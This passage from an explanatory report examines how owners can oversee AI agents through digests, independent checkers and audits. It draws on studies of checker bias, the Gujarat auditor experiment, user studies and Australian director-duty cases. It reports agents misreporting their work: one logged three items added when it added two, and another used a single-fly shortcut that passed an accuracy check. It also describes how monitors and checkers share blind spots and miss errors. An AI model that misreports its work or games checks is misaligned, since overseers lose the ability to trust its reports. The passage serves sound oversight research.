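Using a different model removes the simplest form of the bias but not all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, and one in which they favoured models that behaved like them. A supplier could offer two products with different names that both run on versions of the same model, and the owner might treat their answers as independent opinions.

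Two models can also make the same mistake without favouring each other. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model could fail in the same ways. Suppose the writer omits 20 of a month's 100 consequential decisions because it considers them routine. If the checker finds 60% of omissions whatever their kind, 8 remain. A checker with similar ideas about what is routine might find only 20% of them, which leaves 16, though the digest would be labelled "checked by a second model" in both cases.

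A model's choices vary little from one summary to the next, which is also a reason not to run the same model twice, even if it had no bias. A second run could catch a careless slip but would probably pick out the same grants as important.

### Checkers that are too strict

The AI judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested was too lenient, but other models make the opposite error. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), three models had a verified record of events and had to decide whether the source reporting on those events was honest or lying. Each model faced two kinds of history:

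| Model | Honest sources cleared | Lying sources caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 76% and 84% | 93% and 94% |
| Llama 70B | 52% and 74% | 100% and 100% |
| Qwen 72B | 42% and 62% | 100% and 100% |

Qwen 72B reliably flags false reports, but it also flags many honest ones, so a test using only false reports would overrate it. If 10 of 100 digests contained a false claim, it would flag all 10. Even at the lower of its two false-alarm rates for honest sources, it would also flag about 34 of the other 90, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. At the higher rate, it would flag about 52 of the 90.

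The three models are weaker than current commercial ones, which may do better, and judging a source is a different task from checking a digest sentence by sentence. The result is mainly useful as a warning that a supplier that wants to show how good its checker is should test it on accurate digests as well as flawed ones.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

The owner could instead hire a human auditor, who is less likely to share a model's blind spots but may want to keep the client happy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat.

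Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid for the audit. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

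The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around the state's two largest cities. For two years, about half of them followed new rules, which they entered by random draw:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
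- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. For smoke and dust from boilers, auditors under the old rules put 93% of factories within the legal limit. The engineers found 59% of them above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

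| Smoke and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms taking the new jobs.

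About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also emitting less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that tests public policies. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity. Factories slightly over the limit had less to fear, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

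Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently repeated also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised somebody might check there too.

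The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, and call both figures tentative. Gujarat adopted the approach in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits whom. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that the new scheme cited the study's findings and that experts recheck the auditors' work.

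### Does this apply to AI checkers?

Auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but had an incentive not to do so accurately. AI checkers often lack the necessary skill instead. In FeedbackTrace, monitors often failed to pick out the decision that mattered, although they had nothing to gain by missing it. Making a checker independent therefore doesn't ensure that it is capable. The Gujarat reforms changed auditors' incentives, so similar reforms can't be expected to reduce AI checkers' errors of judgement by 80%.

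The supplier's commercial motives can still bias an AI checker. A language model doesn't lose business by writing a harsh report, but the company that sells it might. If a supplier tries five checkers and keeps the one that produces the fewest customer complaints, it will tend to end up with a lenient one, even if nobody intended that. The factories in Gujarat did much the same when they shopped for auditors. The obvious remedy is for the owner, or someone with no stake in the result, to choose the checker. The acting AI shouldn't choose it or write its instructions. The checker should also treat anything the acting AI wrote in the log, such as "owner approved this", as a claim to verify.

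The fixed fee also has to be high enough to pay for a full check. Audits in Gujarat were priced below the cost of the measurements they were supposed to include, and auditors left some measurements out. If a supplier allows only a few cents per digest, its checker may read only the first part of a busy month's log.

Repeating a random sample of the work probably carries over best to AI checkers, because it reveals errors whatever their cause. In Gujarat it also changed how auditors behaved, but repeating a fifth of an AI checker's work won't make it more careful unless someone retrains or replaces it. The results therefore have to go to a person who can change the checker. They could also be used as a reward in training, and would be a better one than the owner's satisfaction with the digest.

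Pollution is also easier to check than the importance of a decision. The auditors had a fixed list of pollutants, and the engineers could measure them at the same outlet. Two people who reread a month of the shop's log might disagree about which decisions belonged in the digest, as the two clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's suggestions often did.

The factories cleaned up because accurate reports led to penalties. An accurate digest won't make the shop's AI behave better unless the owner acts on it by tightening a grant or changing suppliers.

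### A possible division of work

If no single writer is good at everything, the owner can split the job:

1. Software prints every grant with its limits, the date and who gave it, straight from the record.
2. A model other than the acting AI drafts the explanation. It describes what the grants allow in combination, what has changed since last month, and which decisions the owner might want to reconsider.
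3. The acting AI may add its reasons and any faults it admits, under a heading that identifies them as its own account.
4. A checker that the acting AI didn't choose goes through the record and looks for each consequential item in the digest.
5. The owner draws a few items from the record herself.

The first step has the best support, because keeping limits in a separate list worked so well in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The second step is more speculative, because none of the experiments compares digests written from the same record by an acting AI and an outside model. For the fourth step, the evidence for checking from the record to the digest is stronger than the evidence for any particular checker.

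The owner's part can be small, but only she can do it, because nobody else knows she was thinking of dropping a supplier. Reviewing two draws a month from her five consequential grants would take a few minutes and show her whether the other steps are working. A principal with thousands of grants, such as a large company, would need to delegate even this review, preferably to somebody who doesn't report to the team that runs the AI.

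Running two extra models on a month's record may cost little, since OmitEHR checked a hospital summary for at most $0.13. A human auditor who charged $100 an hour and spent two hours a month on the shop would cost far more, at $2,400 a year. If the AI wrongly pays ten refunds a month at the average of $146, it wastes $17,520 a year, and the auditor saves more than her fee if she prevents a fifth of that. If it wrongly pays one a month, it wastes $1,752 a year, which is less than her fee. For a shop with 20 grants and small sums at stake, the printed list and the owner's own draws may be enough. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that the amount of information collected should depend on how risky the agent's work is.

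The loss of privacy is harder to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a complete log may contain the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of its access credentials, which makes it attractive to thieves. If the drafter and the checker come from different companies, two more organisations receive the log. The shop owner might not realise that producing the digest, which warns her about customer addresses going to couriers, also sent those addresses to two AI companies. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party only the records and detail it needs. Software could replace each customer's name with a consistent code before the drafter sees the refunds. If it removed the names instead, nobody would notice that four refunds went to the same customer.

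Shared errors are the most serious objection, because the owner can't see them. If the drafter and the checker both consider a contract renewal routine, the digest will omit it and the checker won't flag the omission. The owner may then trust the two models more than she would have trusted one. A supplier could test for this by measuring what share of omissions the checker finds when researchers delete consequential items at random from good digests, and what share it finds among the drafter's own omissions. If it finds 60% of the random deletions but only 20% of the drafter's omissions, the two models probably overlook the same things, and the owner needs a different checker.

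## Do principals who read the summary know what they have handed over?

Even a digest that an outside model drafts and a separate checker approves is useful only if the principal knows more after reading it. The easy way to find out is to ask her whether she feels informed, but people can feel informed when they aren't. In a study of people supervising a coding agent, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the feeling and the fact separately, along with the effort people made. Each measure has a counterpart for a digest:

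| Measure | In the coding study | For a digest |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How confident people were in the result, and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each from 1 to 5 | How well the owner thinks she knows what her AI may do |
| Behavioural oversight | Whether they inspected the code, reread the requirements or ran tests of their own | Whether she opened the record and looked anything up |
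| Effective oversight | Whether they fixed a defect that the researchers had planted | Whether she can say correctly what the AI may do |

The best experiments on this subject test whether people catch errors in an agent's finished work, not whether they know what the agent is allowed to do. They are therefore better evidence about misplaced confidence than about how much a summary would teach its reader.

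### A better display that didn't catch more errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its steps, screenshots and summaries.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order, when it had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

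The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A shop owner could make the same mistake with a summary such as "read the complaint, checked the order, paid the refund", which sounds sensible whether or not the customer deserved the money.

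For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages:

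| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people catch errors faster, but they didn't catch more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from people accepting right answers that had been rejected with the old display. People also became more confident in their mistakes.

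The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the one for confidence in wrongly accepted answers only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in the results. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

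Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They added the ticks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A digest could mislead the shop owner in the same way by putting a tick beside "deleted old email only after you confirmed" based only on the AI's report.

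### Checking without finding the problem

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the built-in checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

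Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, their confidence averaged 4.12 after a failure and 4.30 after a success. Yet the success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

Few of these failures came from not trying. The researchers traced how far people got with the 71 silent defects:

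| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without following this path.

One task shows why general checking often failed. The program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Similarly, scrolling through the record is a check, but a shop owner will find the missing condition on deleting email only if she compares that grant with the digest.

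People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing a person with herself. People who generally rated themselves highly hadn't necessarily checked more than people who rated themselves low, so a supplier couldn't identify its best-informed customers by asking how carefully they read.

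A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, people might read a monthly digest carefully when it reports an error in March, then skim it in April.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

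### What people rely on in practice

Outside the laboratory, people have even less reason to check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. One developer read and approved every line of code, but many relied on shortcuts, such as skimming the agent's summary of its changes, spot-checking a few files, or treating passing tests as proof that the code was right.

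Some of these shortcuts compare one part of the agent's account with another. One developer checked whether the agent's work and summary matched the reasons it had given. Others judged the work by the quality of the plan. This is risky because a report can match the plan and still be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when the work departs from the plan, reports tend to follow the plan.

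Developers also tended to trust the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check its work. One said he usually had to trust the model about software libraries he had never used. A shop owner might do the same with a contract clause she didn't understand, even though she most needs an explanation there.

Dhanorkar and colleagues don't consider the shortcuts lazy, since developers can't review everything and still save time. A full review can involve a lot of reading. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words.

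Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own data. One agent was supposed to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's accuracy check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Similarly, an owner who confirms that the refund total is right does not learn whether the AI considered each complaint.

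A quick check can still be useful if the reader knows what to expect. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the movements of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The shop owner could similarly compare the refund total with her bank statement. Neither check catches everything. For example, the plot could look normal even when an error had shifted every label by one video frame.

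The interviews and the fieldwork aren't fully independent, because Passi worked on both. They also concern developers and scientists, who know more about agents than most principals and can inspect the work in more detail.

### How to test what a reader knows

Neither experiment tested whether people knew what they had authorised or compared people who read a summary with people who read its source. The experiment on product reviews did compare such groups, but it measured what they would buy rather than what they knew. A direct test of a digest would be to ask the principal what her AI may now do without consulting her, and to score her answers against the record.

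Questions about specific situations work better than "What can your AI do?" because they test whether the principal knows the limits as well as the grants. Here are ten for the shop owner, with her answers after reading the digest that omitted three consequential grants and the condition on deleting email. The digest mentions routine grants, including reordering wrapping paper, and she assumes the AI can't do anything the digest leaves out.

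| Can the AI do this without asking you? | Record | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a $180 refund | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a $250 refund | No | No |
| Accept a 4% price rise from a supplier | Yes | **No** |
| Accept a 7% price rise | No | No |
| Renew a contract for 12 months | Yes | **No** |
| Renew a contract for 24 months | No | No |
| Give a customer's address to a courier | Yes | **No** |
| Give a customer's address to an advertiser | No | No |
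| Reorder wrapping paper | Yes | Yes |
| Delete old email | No | **Yes** |

She scores six out of ten, correctly identifying only two of the five things the AI can do but four of the five it can't. Someone who had read nothing and answered "no" to every question would score five, so the two halves of the test need separate scores.

She gets ten out of ten when the same answers are scored against the digest, because every answer follows from what she read and her assumption about the rest. This shows that the problem was an error in the digest, which she understood perfectly. If she had also scored badly against the digest, it might have been too long or badly worded, or she might not have read it.

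The test could also measure whether she *feels* informed by asking how sure she is of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100%. If her confidence averages 90% but she gets only 60% right, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A redesigned digest could raise her certainty without raising her score, as the new display seems to have done in the third study.

Ten questions are too few to judge one person, since someone guessing at random would get six or more right about 38% of the time. A supplier would need many readers or a longer test. It should also repeat the test some weeks later with new questions, to see how much readers remember.

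### Features that might help

Several features might help a digest inform its reader, but the evidence for them is thin:

| Feature | Example | What people's reactions or tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Changes since the last digest | "New: may renew contracts for up to 12 months" | Three people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted clearer updates when the agent changed its plan. The researchers didn't test this separately. |
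| Consequential grants first | Address sharing before opening hours | One person in the second study suggested putting the most important assumptions first. The researchers didn't test the order. |
| Limits in the original words | "Only after I confirm" | Keeping limits in a separate list helped AI agents in *Lost in Context Compaction*, but that study didn't test human readers. |
| A list of what was left out | "12 refunds not reviewed" | The new display in the third study marked information the agent hadn't found, but the researchers tested it only together with the other changes. |
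| A decision for the principal | "Keep, shorten or withdraw contract renewals?" | Participants in the third study had to judge every answer and still accepted wrong ones. The study had no group without a decision to make. |

A drawback of a list of changes is that it would mention the contract renewal grant only in the month the owner gave it. People would still want one, as Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest, because developers felt they had to review all of an agent's code again whenever it fixed something. The digest could show changes every month and the full list of grants every quarter.

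Saying what is missing probably has the most direct value, because the reader can't work it out from the rest of the page. One participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs conveyed unjustified confidence. In the third study, two people suspected that something had been left out when the overview listed few or no assumptions. A writer who puts "nothing left out" in a digest should therefore explain how they know.

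A request for a decision may achieve little if the owner can approve everything without thinking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing "cognitive forcing", which pushes people to think instead of accepting the AI's answer. The digest could ask "Can your AI renew a contract without asking you?" and show the answer only after the owner replies. She would then learn about a gap in her knowledge while she could still change the grant. The digest would take longer to read, though, and she might come to resent a monthly quiz.

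### Does the principal have a duty to read?

Company directors face a similar problem, because they approve documents that other people prepare. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered seven directors of the Centro property group who had approved its 2007 accounts. One company's accounts classified about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and didn't disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. The court accepted that the directors were intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that they had breached their duty of care.

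The judge allowed directors to delegate the preparation of accounts, but each director still had to read and understand the accounts before approving them, and compare them with their own knowledge of the company. The judge disagreed with the directors' objection that such a demanding standard would leave Australian companies without directors.

He also found that the directors would easily have spotted the omissions if they had read carefully. They could have done so because they already knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees. Likewise, a shop owner can spot that her digest omits a permission or limit only if she remembers giving or setting it.

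The same court returned to the subject in *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about the casino company Star Entertainment. According to the Crown Solicitor's Office's *Legal alert*, the court ruled on 5 March 2026 that two senior executives had breached their duties. The case against the non-executive directors, who didn't run the company day to day, failed. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that their board papers contained some of the relevant information, but it was sometimes in an appendix or understated in the chief executive's report. The directors could rely on the chief executive and the company's chief lawyer to raise serious risks, and nothing had given them reason to stop relying on them.

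HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) reports the view of the judge, Michael Lee, that the volume of board papers does not excuse directors from reading them and knowing what they contain. The law firm adds that directors should ask questions if anything makes them doubt the information they are getting.

According to the Governance Institute of Australia, Lee also accepted that AI could help directors find their way through large amounts of material, but warned against using its summaries as a substitute for careful reading. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* quotes him as writing that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". His remarks probably didn't affect the outcome, because the events in the case took place from 2017 to 2019, before AI summaries of board papers were common. Still, Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026)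 advises directors that relying on such summaries doesn't remove their duties or their potential liability.

These rulings apply to directors of Australian companies, who look after other people's money. A shop owner who neglects her own digest mostly risks her own money, although her customers also have an interest in who receives their addresses. The defence that succeeded in *Bekier* might be harder for directors to use if they relied on an AI. It depended on senior officers whose job was to raise serious risks, and an AI that acts for the company holds no such office. AI summaries are also known to omit things, and a court might decide that this gave the directors reason to doubt them.

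A duty to read the summary also assumes that reading it can inform the principal. Passi and Singh warn that people who supervise agents without enough time, authority or information can end up blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. A company that asks a manager to sign off a monthly digest could give her the ten questions to check whether the digest informs her. If managers who read the digest carefully still don't know what the AI may do, the company should change the digest before it blames them for missing something.
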